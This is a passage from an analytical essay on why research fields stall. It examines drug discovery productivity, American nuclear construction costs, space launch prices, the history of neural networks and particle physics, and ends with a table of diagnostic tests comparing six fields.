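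Companies also gave up some good tests voluntarily. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black developed drugs for angina, probably by testing compounds on beating guinea pig heart tissue. A colleague of Scannell's later worked with Black on drugs to reduce stomach acid. Scannell recalls that the team sometimes used live animals, so one test could measure a compound's strength, its side effects and how the body handled it. Each round of testing was slow and covered few compounds. Later companies often began by finding the compound that bound most tightly to a single protein, and discovered too late that it was unsuitable in every other way.

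Nobody has measured how validity changed over the decades, which is the main weakness of this account. To do so, researchers would have to test many compounds in each model and then give them all to patients, including those that failed in the model. Scannell and Bosley show that a small fall in validity *could* cancel out enormous gains in speed, but they present the fall as a hypothesis. The account still has an advantage over the usual explanation that the easy drugs have already been found, because researchers could measure validity, at least roughly, separately from the cost of a drug.

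A company that develops a better model may also earn little from it. Once it publishes early trial results, competitors can see which biological target works and make their own drugs against it without having paid for the model. A new compound, by contrast, gets a strong patent. Scannell reports that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, chosen with the help of models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Academics have little reason to improve the models either, because years spent checking whether a mouse model matches a human disease rarely lead to a famous paper.

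The same arithmetic applies to AI. A system that scores millions of compounds against a poor model will mostly find compounds that do well in that model, whether or not they work in patients. Scannell is more hopeful about companies that first build a realistic test or collect data from patients, and then use AI to get more out of it. In the table, this corresponds to reaching a correlation of 0.6 before paying for the extra tests.

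### The move to riskier diseases

If good generics push companies towards harder diseases, their choice of projects should reflect this. In *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D*, Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni (2011) checked the records of more than 28,000 compounds that companies had investigated since 1990. They found that research had become more concentrated in areas with a high risk of failure.

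*Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni, 2012) reports that between the 1990s and 2000–2007, drugs for cancer and the immune system rose from 22 to 30 percent of projects, while heart and circulation drugs fell from 11 to 6 percent. Only 1.8 percent of the cancer and immune projects succeeded, compared with 4.9 percent of the heart projects. But successful cancer and immune drugs averaged $105 million in annual sales, compared with $46 million for heart drugs.

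Companies therefore gave up little in expected sales by moving from heart drugs to cancer and immune drugs. Multiplying the chance of success by average sales gives about $2.2 million a year for each heart project and $1.9 million for each cancer or immune project. As generic heart drugs accumulated, a new heart drug would probably have sold less than the average. But 100 heart projects would produce about five drugs and 100 cancer and immune projects about two, so productivity measured in drugs per project would fall by more than half.

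Riccaboni estimates that projects begun in 2000–2004 would yield fewer than half as many new drugs a year as those begun in the 1990s. He blames this decline on the change in the mix of projects, and argues that the success rate would have stayed the same if companies had kept the old mix.

The broad disease categories in Riccaboni's data don't support an effect that large. If each category keeps its average success rate and only the mix changes, the overall rate falls from about 4.5 to 4.2 percent. For the change of mix to explain the rest of the decline, companies must have moved towards riskier diseases within each category, for example from easier cancers to harder ones. Riccaboni finds such a shift when he divides the categories more finely, with projects concentrating in areas such as obesity, Alzheimer's and cancer. But projects aimed at the same disease may also have become less likely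 to succeed, and the broad figures can't rule that out.

High rewards can lower success rates in another way. Scannell told Lubroth that American cancer drug prices have attracted so much money that many companies now pursue the same few targets. He calls this "gold-rush economics" and suspects that the average company does poorly as a result, though he has not seen a proper analysis.

### What has happened since 2010

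Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. According to Scannell's OECD chapter, Ringel and colleagues reported in 2020 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of R&D spending had stopped falling and risen modestly. Annual approvals roughly doubled, but the average new drug had fewer eligible patients, partly because companies were doing more work on rare diseases.

Drug candidates also became less likely to fail, according to *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020), which followed more than 50,000 projects. It compared projects that entered each stage of development in 2010–2013 with those from the previous decade. Failure rates fell at every stage, though the fall in final-stage trials could have been due to chance. Failures in clinical trials were still more common than in the 1990s. Smaller biotechnology companies accounted for much of the improvement.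 Their failure rate in final-stage trials fell from 78 to 64 percent, while that of established drug companies rose from 64 to 66 percent.

The share of new projects aimed at rare diseases grew from 3 percent in 1990 to about 16 percent in 2017. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, which makes it easier to build a good laboratory model and to find the patients a drug should help. Scannell sees this as evidence that predictive validity matters. But drugs for rare diseases also compete with few good generics, and regulators offer many of them faster approval. Better models, weaker competition and faster approval would each have led to more drugs for rare diseases, so the increase doesn't show which mattered most.

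Alzheimer's disease is a more informative case. Newcomers don't have to beat an excellent, cheap drug, and an effective treatment would have an enormous market. Companies tried to develop one, but Pammolli and colleagues cite a count of 86 projects over ten years that led to a single approval. They also found that final-stage failures among nervous system drugs as a whole rose after 2010. Neither competition from generics nor a lack of reward can explain this record. The more likely causes are the difficulty of the disease and researchers' poor models of it.

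The old decline has not resumed since 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since then. If the number had kept halving every nine years, a billion dollars in 2025 would have bought less than a third as many drugs as in 2010. Charles River, a company that does research for drug makers, reports that 46 new drugs were approved in 2025, compared with 20 in 2005.

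Productivity has not clearly begun to rise. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, put the cost of a new drug at over $3.5 billion. It found that efficiency had stabilised, but that too many drugs still failed late in development for this to count as a lasting recovery. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* gives a lower cost for the largest companies, but one that rose from $1.19 billion per drug in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025.

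Deloitte estimates that the annual return large companies can expect on their late-stage drug pipelines fell from 10.1 percent in 2010 to 1.5 percent in 2019, rose during the pandemic, dropped to 1.2 percent in 2022 and reached 7.0 percent in 2025. Most of the latest rise comes from GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes. Without them, Deloitte puts the 2025 return at 2.9 percent, down from 3.8 percent the year before. A few very profitable drugs can therefore make research look healthy to investors even when most of it is not improving.

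Scannell thinks the industry's recent returns were probably below the cost of capital, the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. If so, companies have less reason to keep expanding their research, and there are early signs that its growth has stopped. The number of drugs in development rose every year from 2001 to 2025, from about 6,000 to nearly 24,000, then fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. Citeline, the data firm that compiled the count, thinks a change in its methods inflated the 2025 figure and that the true number has been fairly flat for the past few years. If spending also levels off, the number of new drugs will grow only if research becomes more productive.

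## Four comparison cases: nuclear power, space launch, neural networks and particle physics

In drug research, scientific difficulty, rewards and regulation all changed together, so it is hard to tell how much damage each did. The causes are easier to separate in four other fields because their funding histories differ. American reactor and rocket builders spent heavily for decades while their products stayed expensive or became more so. Neural network researchers lost most of their support and later regained it. Particle physicists have kept large budgets but have found no new elementary particle since 2012.

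### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s, but no plant began construction between 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and 2009. Construction costs, in 2010 dollars, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the accident, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* A lack of research money doesn't explain this. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one member of the International Energy Agency spends more public money on nuclear research than the United States.

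Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that the technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. This counts against the view that costs must rise as engineers make reactors larger and safer. According to Pielke's summary of their data, South Korea's first commercial reactor cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, and two that it began in 1997 cost $1,690. French costs rose only modestly while the state utility repeated a design, and rose more when it moved to a more complex one. South Korea also has a single utility, which designs, builds and runs all its reactors, according to the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the study's three authors worked.

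Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Suppose a utility spends $5 billion on a plant at an even pace and borrows at 8 percent. It owes about $6.1 billion at the end if construction takes five years, and about $8.2 billion if it takes twelve. Ignoring interest hides much of the cost of delay. They calculate that the study used a total of €73 billion for France, when the full cost was €106 billion.

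They also point out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from its own utility without an independent audit. China now provides a second example. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (2025) reports that Chinese construction costs have halved since 2000, as builders standardised their designs and developed domestic suppliers. Rising costs are therefore probably avoidable, but the best evidence for this comes from these two countries, and Eash-Gates and colleagues note that outsiders have verified few of the cost figures from either.

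The American figures are more detailed. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four standard American designs they checked, though later copies of a design should cost less if builders learn from repetition. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. For one design, utilities were paying far more in 1987 than in 1976 for much the same reactor, and 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings.

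Regulators contributed by changing the rules during construction. Pielke cites a count of official design and construction guides that grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The changes often applied to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A utility can plan for a strict rule it knows in advance, but when a rule changes halfway through construction, the utility pays for some of the work twice and pays interest on what it has already spent while it waits for a new design. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants, though the rule changes may not explain the whole difference.

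Work on site also slowed. Between 1976 and 1987, workers' output per hour on containment buildings, the airtight steel and concrete structures around reactors, fell by about 40 percent for steel and 50 percent for concrete. Overall productivity in American construction fell by only about 14 percent over the period studied. Interviews suggested that nuclear construction workers lost 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor site management. They lacked tools and materials, worked in crowded areas or had to wait for other crews.

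Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate how much each cause added to the cost of the containment building between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety oversight that interrupted work on site, about 30 percent to research and development, mainly design changes, and the remaining 40 percent or so to other declines in site performance. Safety rules probably account for more than 30 percent of the increase, because safety was also one reason for the design changes. The building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so the shares could be quite different for the rest of the plant.

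Lost experience can't have started the rise in costs, because they soared while the industry was still building many reactors. It matters more for the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites a US energy department report that attributes the overruns partly to a workforce with little experience after a 30-year gap in construction. Concrete work at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina took 8 to 13 times as long as industry guidelines assumed. The second Vogtle reactor cost less than the first, as one would expect if the workers were relearning the job.

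Koomey and colleagues argue that the industry was in trouble anyway, since 40 percent of American cancellations happened before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, which made new plants of any kind less attractive. But the rules had been multiplying since the early 1970s, so the early cancellations don't show that regulation was harmless. Weak demand is a better explanation for the drop in reactor orders than for the increase in the work needed to build each reactor.

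### Space launch

In 2024 dollars, the average cost of sending a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s, then hardly changed for two decades. By 2025 it was $3,868. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, calculated these figures from more than 4,400 launches. Using a statistical test, they date the acceleration of the decline to 2010, the year SpaceX first launched its Falcon 9 rocket.

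Governments kept paying for new rockets throughout the stall. The table shows some of the results, using figures in 2018 dollars from *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* by Jones (2018), a NASA engineer.

| Rocket | First launch | Cost per kilogram to low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 1968 | $5,200 |
| Space shuttle | 1981 | $61,700 |
| Ariane 44 | 1988 | $17,900 |
| Titan IV | 1989 | $24,700 |
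| Falcon 9 | 2010 | $2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy | 2018 | $1,400 |

A shortage of ideas is a poor explanation for this stall, because no Western rocket beat the Saturn V's cost per kilogram for 42 years. The comparison is somewhat generous to the Saturn V, which was cheap per kilogram only when full, and few customers had 140 tonnes to launch. But engineers knew of other ways to save money. A 1996 textbook that Jones cites recommended simpler vehicles, fewer parts and ordinary industrial production, and attributed the lack of progress to institutional barriers.

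The main American customer for launches was the government, which needed reliable rockets and had little reason to press for cheap ones. It often used cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a company's costs and add a fee. If the company finds a way to save $100 million under such a contract, most of the saving goes to the government, whereas under a fixed-price contract the company would keep it. Politicians also valued the jobs that rocket programmes created in their districts, so a design that needed fewer workers could lose political support.

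When NASA needed cargo deliveries to the International Space Station, it offered companies fixed payments and let them design their own rockets. Using a cost model, NASA estimated that developing the Falcon 9 in the traditional way would have cost $1,383 million, while SpaceX's actual cost was estimated at $443 million. The contract doesn't explain the whole difference, because SpaceX also made most parts itself and its young engineers worked a lot of unpaid overtime.

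Reuse had little to do with the first big drop in launch cost. The Falcon 9's price was already low in 2018, when SpaceX had reused only a few of the rockets. Jones gives more credit to simple design, such as nine identical engines, and to in-house manufacturing. The space shuttle had been reusable since 1981, but it needed about 11,000 people for launch operations and cost a great deal to refurbish between flights. Reuse became important later, as SpaceX increased its launches to more than 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025.

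Jones also blames a lack of competition, because one company, United Launch Alliance, dominated American government launches. But Boeing and Lockheed Martin created that company only in 2006, three decades after costs had stopped falling. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) describes its creation as a "merger-to-monopoly". The dominant buyer fits the timing better because it had been there all along.

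Launches may have stayed expensive because too few customers wanted them, rather than because institutions failed. Terzi and Nicoli find that costs have fallen by about 21 percent each time the total payload ever launched has doubled, a pattern that many industries share. The market was small before companies began buying their own communications satellites. But costs fell by only 17 percent per doubling during the Cold War, compared with 44 percent afterwards, so low volume doesn't fully explain the high costs. Until 1995, costs within individual families of rockets rose. Governments wanted to use their own countries' rockets whatever the price, which kept expensive models in use.

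The recent fall may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Terzi and Nicoli leave out each rocket's development cost, and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX's Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) reports that SpaceX's launch business lost money in 2025 on revenue of about $4.1 billion. Even if the Falcon 9's true cost were twice its advertised price, it would still be less than a third of Jones's average of $18,500 for rockets from 1970 to 2000.

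### Neural networks

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that machines of this kind can't perform certain tasks. The most famous example is switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both inputs are off, the total is zero and the perceptron must stay off, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each input alone must switch it on, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are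 on.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit switches on when at least one input is on, another when both are, and a third when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that layered machines could do more, but doubted that studying them would yield much. Nobody yet had a practical way to train the units in the middle.

Many people later described the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. The sociologist Olazaran argues that this view owed much to the growing power of symbolic AI, a rival approach that gave computers explicit rules for reasoning and whose supporters had more money and authority. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and only scattered groups carried on the work.

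The Lighthill report of 1973 came too late to start this decline, though it often appears in the same story. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote it for Britain's Science Research Council and mainly criticized robotics and general-purpose reasoning programs. He argued that their methods worked on small problems but failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Britain then withdrew support from most of its AI research, and American military funders also became more demanding in the 1970s. Both changes made it harder to work on AI of any kind.

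One missing idea was *backpropagation*, which starts from a network's error and works backwards to calculate how to adjust each connection. In his 1974 doctoral thesis, Paul Werbos proposed using it to train neural networks, but it became popular only in 1986, after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what it could do. More funding might well have shortened that delay, because more people would have been looking for such a method and ready to use it.

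Funders can miss an idea like this when they all rely on the same advice. Suppose ten funders each have a 10 percent chance of supporting an unfashionable approach. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will support it is 65 percent. If they all follow the same few experts, the chance is only 10 percent, even with the same total budget. American AI research in the 1960s was closer to the second case, since a few military offices supplied most of the money.

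Besides the belief and the idea, neural networks needed computing power and examples to learn from. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with about 10,000 adjustable values to read handwritten digits, and the training took three days on a workstation. Recognising objects in ordinary photographs needed far more of both. Neural networks were out of fashion again from the 1990s until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image recognition contest with a network called AlexNet. It had about 60 million adjustable values and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

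Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. One of the fastest computers of 1970 managed about ten million a second in practice, so the training would have taken it about 1,600 years. Specialised hardware might have been faster, but a commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that it would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Ordinary computers saved money by reusing one small processor, whereas a network built in hardware needs many connections at once.

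Funders' disbelief therefore probably delayed backpropagation by several years, but a shortage of computing power and data explains most of the wait for AlexNet. Graphics cards became easy to program for general purposes around 2007, and the ImageNet photograph collection appeared in 2009. AlexNet followed three years later, even though most image-recognition researchers were still sceptical.

### Particle physics

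Particle physicists had both money and confidence. Their main theory, the Standard Model, took shape in the 1970s and describes all the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists found its last missing particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. The two largest experiments there each involve thousands of scientists, and a joint 2015 paper on the Higgs mass had more than 5,000 authors. Physicists have also found dozens of new combinations of known particles at the LHC, but no confirmed elementary particle outside the Standard Model.

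Depletion is easier to test in particle physics than in most fields, because a particle's mass roughly indicates how hard it is to find. Colliders turn energy into mass, so producing a heavier particle takes a more energetic collision.

| Particle | Year of discovery | Mass (proton = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Charm quark | 1974 | 1.4 |
| Bottom quark | 1977 | 4.5 |
| W boson | 1983 | 86 |
| Z boson | 1983 | 97 |
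| Top quark | 1995 | 184 |
| Higgs boson | 2012 | 133 |

Physicists mostly found lighter particles before heavier ones, as we would expect if the easiest discoveries run out first. The Higgs is lighter than the top quark but was found later because it is much harder to detect. Only about one in a billion collisions at the LHC produces one.

Each step up in energy is also expensive. A circular proton collider's maximum energy is proportional to the strength of its magnets multiplied by the radius of its ring, so reaching higher energies requires stronger magnets or a larger ring. The LHC already has a 27-kilometre tunnel and superconducting magnets close to the practical limit of their material. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, has proposed a 91-kilometre successor whose first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs.

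Particle physics looks like a case of depletion at the energies physicists can reach, though there may be nothing left to find. Before the LHC opened, theorists had good reason to expect a discovery because, without the Higgs or something like it, their equations gave probabilities above 100 percent at energies the collider could reach. They have no such guarantee for the next collider. Any undiscovered particles could be slightly too heavy for the LHC, a million times too heavy, or light but interact so weakly that colliders rarely produce them.

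Some physicists think funders chose the wrong experiments. The theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that her colleagues trusted mathematical beauty too much. Many of them expected the LHC to find supersymmetric particles, heavier partners of the known ones, but it didn't. A field that depends on one enormous machine can't easily hedge against such a mistake. CERN's member states approved the LHC in 1994, and it shaped the careers of thousands of physicists for decades.

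The best evidence for this objection comes from neutrinos, very light particles that the original Standard Model treated as massless. In 1998 physicists using a huge underground tank of water in Japan showed that neutrinos change from one type to another, which requires at least some of them to have mass. They discovered this without a high-energy collider. But other experiments of this kind have been less successful. Physicists have spent decades looking for dark matter with increasingly sensitive underground detectors and have yet to confirm a single particle. The objection would be much stronger if these cheaper searches were finding things while the LHC found nothing. Because both have failed, depletion is the likelier explanation for now, though not by a wide margin, since nobody knows which of the untried experiments would have worked.

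### Can a field become too large?

Large fields may also slow down because their members can't keep up with one another's work. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected that researchers with too much to read would fall back on famous papers, and that new ideas arriving at once would compete for attention, and none would become widely known.

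Citation data fit this prediction. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1 percent of papers received 1.5 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 percent when it published 100,000. The ranking of the top 50 papers also changed less from year to year. Across all subjects, the predicted correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000.

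Chu and Evans also measured how often new work replaces old. They count a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. The predicted share of disruptive papers falls from 49 percent in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year to 27 percent at 10,000 and 13 percent at 100,000.

If crowding causes this pattern, the pattern could be mistaken for a depletion of ideas, but it would ease if researchers published less or paid more attention to unfamiliar work. However, citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to progress. The disruption measure can also fall because researchers list more references than they used to, which makes them more likely to cite a paper's predecessors along with the paper itself.

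The cause is uncertain too. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a young field may explore many directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. In that case, a stable set of famous papers would be a sign of success. They still find that field size has an effect after accounting for the passage of time, and that even experienced researchers cite the famous papers more often as their field grows. These findings make crowding a more plausible cause, but don't rule out others.

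Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, does not fit the theory well. Artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects in the data, yet deep learning became its dominant method within a few years of 2012. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the study, suggests that new tools can still spread quickly when a small laboratory can check them. Anyone who doubted AlexNet, a 2012 network, could train a similar one on a couple of graphics cards in about a week. A physicist with an unfashionable theory about very heavy particles may have to persuade several governments to build a collider before the theory can be tested.

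## Tests for finding the cause of a stall

An outsider looking only at results could not have known that particle physicists were short of discoveries within reach while rocket builders were not. The cases suggest seven more informative things to check, and we expect different findings for each of the four causes.

| Test | Idea depletion | Incentive collapse | Institutional obstruction | Input shortage |
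|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What fell first? | Results, while effort holds or grows | Effort | Results, after a rule changes, or effort, after a funder leaves | Results, while the input's price climbs |
| 2. What happened to yield on the same kind of project? | It fell | It held or rose | It fell where the rule applies | It fell per dollar, but not per unit of the scarce input |
| 3. Where do projects fail? | In discovery, or in trials if laboratory models are poor | On the shelf, or after approval | At the step the rule or buyer controls | In the queue for the input |
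| 4. How did researchers outside the market fare? | They stalled too | They kept finding things | They stalled only if they faced the same obstacle | They stalled unless they had their own supply |
| 5. What did a bigger prize do? | It bought few extra results | It brought trials soon and discoveries later | Little, unless it got around the obstacle | It raised the input's price |
| 6. What did a new tool do? | It helped if it opened new ground, then faded | Few people used it | It sped up research but not delivery | It revived the field if it supplied the input |
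| 7. How fast did the field restart? | Slowly, after someone opened new ground | After the usual development time | Soon after the obstacle went | As fast as supply grew |

Obstruction is the hardest of the four causes to recognise, because its effects depend on which stage of the work it blocks. For example, an approval rule keeps finished drugs off the market, while a sceptical funder stops projects before they begin.

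### What fell first

Researchers found most antibiotic classes by 1962, and discovery slowed sharply after that. According to *Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2019), virtually every drug company was still working on antibiotics in the early 1980s. This suggests that companies leaving the field did not cause the slowdown.

Clinical development peaked later still. In *An Analysis of Antibacterial Drug Development Trends in the US, 1980–2019*, Dheman, Mahoney and colleagues (2020) counted the active programmes that had applied to the FDA to test a new antibacterial drug in people, and found that the number peaked at 39 in 1987 and fell to 13 by 2001. In *There is no market for new antibiotics*, Klug, Idiris and colleagues (2021) date the decline in private investment to the early 1980s. Both dates may be right, since a drug that entered trials in 1987 had left the laboratory earlier.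 Either way, effort fell about 20 years after discovery slowed, which points to depletion.

The order of events can mislead when sponsors see depletion coming. Suppose a company closes its laboratory in 1980 because its chemists conclude that they have nearly run out of ideas, but compounds it already owns keep reaching the market until 1990. Effort then falls ten years before results, just as in an incentive collapse, even though the cause was a shortage of ideas. Memos from the time would be better evidence than the order of the two declines, if they show whether managers were complaining about poor leads or poor sales.

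Dating discoveries by product launch causes a similar error. *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* (2025) lists five new antibiotic classes that companies have marketed since 2000, but researchers had found at least two of them, the pleuromutilins and the lipopeptides, before 1990.

### Yield on the same kind of project

Nuclear power allows an unusually clean comparison because American utilities built the same designs repeatedly and paid more each time. Since the designs already existed, neither a shortage of ideas nor a move to harder projects explains the increase. The rules and the organisation of the work are more likely causes.

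In most fields the projects change along with the yield. Dheman and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of the antibacterial programmes begun in the 1980s and 1990s led to an approved drug, but only 23 percent of those begun from 2000 to 2009. The drop is consistent with depletion, but it may partly reflect inexperience, because small companies had by then taken over much of the work from large ones. The count also ended only ten years after the 2009 programmes began, and the successful drugs of that decade typically took more than eight years to win approval. A fair comparison would follow similar drugs, aimed at similar bacteria, from companies with similar experience.

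Even then, an investigator has to know how the prize has changed, because a bigger one draws money into weaker projects and lowers the average yield, as in the five-project example. Measuring yield in more than one unit also helps. If recruiting a trial patient becomes twice as expensive, results per dollar fall while results per patient stay the same, and the cause is more likely to be a shortage of patients than of ideas.

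### Where projects fail

Antibiotics do badly in early discovery and after approval, but rather well in human trials. Screening rarely found a lead. The OECD cites an estimate that 14 percent of all drugs entering trials win approval, with a range of 3 to 45 percent depending on the type of drug and disease. Antibacterials beat that average even in their worse decade, probably partly because many candidates belonged to well-understood classes. Yet some companies went bankrupt while selling a newly approved antibiotic, and Klug and colleagues list Melinta Therapeutics and Achaogen among them.

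The early failures suggest a lack of usable new compounds, and the bankruptcies suggest a lack of reward. No single cause explains both equally well.

However, company records can put a failure at the wrong stage. A company that expects poor sales may drop a good compound before testing it in people, and its files will then show a failed laboratory project. If a company starts rejecting doubtful compounds in the laboratory, it will have more failures there and fewer in trials, even though its ideas are no better or worse. And a trial that ends because too few patients enrolled can look like one that ended because the drug didn't work.

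### Researchers outside the market

Particle physicists have no product to sell, so a collapse in private returns can't explain their lack of new particle discoveries, and depletion remains the most likely cause.

People interpret the same history of antibiotic research in opposite ways. Klug and colleagues say that publicly funded researchers and small companies kept finding promising compounds during the 1980s and 1990s but could not get the money to develop them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Addressing the scientific hurdles facing antibiotic innovation* (2015) says that industry and academia both largely failed over three decades because too much of the basic science was missing.

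They are partly counting different things, since a promising compound is not yet a drug. Daptomycin, a lipopeptide, shows that an abandoned compound can become a useful drug. Eli Lilly discovered it in the 1980s and dropped it because of its side effects. Cubist, a smaller company, changed the dosing, won approval in 2003 and was selling nearly $1 billion worth a year a decade later. This supports Klug and colleagues' scientific argument but weakens their economic one, because a new class had made a great deal of money. Daptomycin works only against Gram-positive bacteria. Hoffman's *Antibacterial Discovery* dates the last new class for Gram-negative bacteria, the quinolones, to more than 50 years ago.

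Researchers outside the market also face incentives. Universities reward new, publishable results, and the public funders of early AI research tended to listen to the same experts. Neural network research could therefore stall in universities and companies at the same time without a shortage of ideas.

### A bigger prize

The vaccine policies that Finkelstein studied are the deciding case. Trials rose quickly after these policies, which shows that companies had held back usable candidates because the reward was too small, but is not evidence that anyone discovered new candidates.

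A larger prize may also appear to do nothing because it was barely larger. *Challenges and opportunities for incentivising antibiotic research and development in Europe* (2023) concludes that the GAIN Act's incentives have not significantly influenced antibiotic research. This is weak evidence that money isn't the problem, because the law gave many drugs very little. It added five years to a drug's protection from generic copies, for a total of up to ten, but this period ran at the same time as the patent (*The future of antibiotics*, 2014). A drug with 12 years of patent left gained nothing, and one with eight years left gained two.

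The extra income also came late. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $100 million that arrives eight years after approval is worth about $18 million to a company deciding ten years before approval. A failed incentive is evidence of depletion only if it would have changed a sensible company's decision.

### A new tool

Researchers had known how to train networks like AlexNet for more than 20 years before it appeared. AlexNet followed soon after they got programmable graphics cards and a large collection of photographs, which suggests that the field had stalled for lack of these inputs.

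Antibiotic companies tried several new tools, each meant to fix a suspected cause of the stall. Silver recounts that companies that blamed a lack of bacterial targets turned to genomics, and those that blamed a lack of samples bought screening robots. Some first separated microbial broths into simpler samples that suited the robots. These tools did not do much to get compounds into bacteria, and discovery did not recover.

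This history is evidence against a pure incentive collapse, because companies came back and paid for the new tools. It is weaker evidence of depletion, since the tools may have sped up steps that weren't limiting progress. If screening accounts for 5 percent of the cost of a drug, even free screening lowers that cost by only 5 percent. Results also worsened as tools improved in drug research as a whole, a puzzle that the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes as still unexplained.

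### The speed of recovery

NASA signed its first agreement with SpaceX for cargo service to the space station in 2006, and the Falcon 9 flew in 2010. The long stall in launch costs therefore ended within about four years of a change in the contract, without any new physics. A field that had run out of ways to save money could hardly have recovered so quickly.

Some quick recoveries don't last. Antibacterial drug development also rebounded substantially between 2002 and 2009, led by small companies, according to Dheman and colleagues. By the end of 2019, the number of active programmes was at an 11-year low, and companies had started fewer in the 2010s than in any of the previous three decades. A brief recovery can happen when newcomers work through compounds that others abandoned, and it ends when the good ones are gone. Someone judging the field during the rebound, in 2009, might well have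 concluded that it had only needed new management.

### Six fields compared

Each entry in the table below gives the cause that the evidence favours. "Depletion" includes problems that were hard from the start, because these tests often can't distinguish the two.

| Test | Antibiotics | Drug research | Nuclear power (US) | Space launch | Neural networks | Particle physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
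| 1. Order | depletion | depletion or obstruction | unclear | depletion or obstruction | unclear | depletion |
| 2. Yield | depletion | unclear | obstruction | obstruction | unclear | depletion |
| 3. Place of failure | depletion and incentives | depletion | obstruction | unclear | input shortage | depletion |
| 4. Outside the market | unclear | unclear | obstruction | obstruction | obstruction | depletion |
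| 5. Bigger prize | unclear | unclear | unclear | obstruction | unclear | unclear |
| 6. New tool | depletion | unclear | unclear | unclear | input shortage | depletion |
| 7. Restart | unclear | unclear | obstruction | obstruction | input shortage | unclear |

The yield entry for antibiotic research refers to soil screening, where new classes became harder to find while the method stayed the same. The place-of-failure entry for drug research is "depletion" because candidates kept failing in patients, which suggests a lack of good laboratory models. In nuclear power, state-backed builders in South Korea and China cut their costs while American builders didn't, and the slow, expensive work at Vogtle suggests that the American industry had lost experienced organisations. The outside-the-market entry for neural networks refers to the funders who turned away from the field together.

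Drug research has some of the best data but the largest number of unclear entries, because few events in its history isolate one cause. Incentive collapse appears only once in the table, but it may not be rare, because the best test for it is a large change in the prize, and governments seldom make such changes.

Adding up the entries in a column would be a mistake, because several can rest on the same evidence. Of the five entries that point to obstruction as the cause of expensive space launches, three rest on SpaceX's success, so those three should count as one.

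### How a stall feeds itself

Two feedback loops make a stall harder to diagnose the longer it lasts. In the first, poor results drive investors away. A company that spends $500 million and finds nothing has no new product to pay for another attempt and no success to show its investors. A smaller budget then probably makes a discovery even less likely, which gives investors another reason to leave. *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance* describes how companies gave up antibiotic programmes because so many projects failed.

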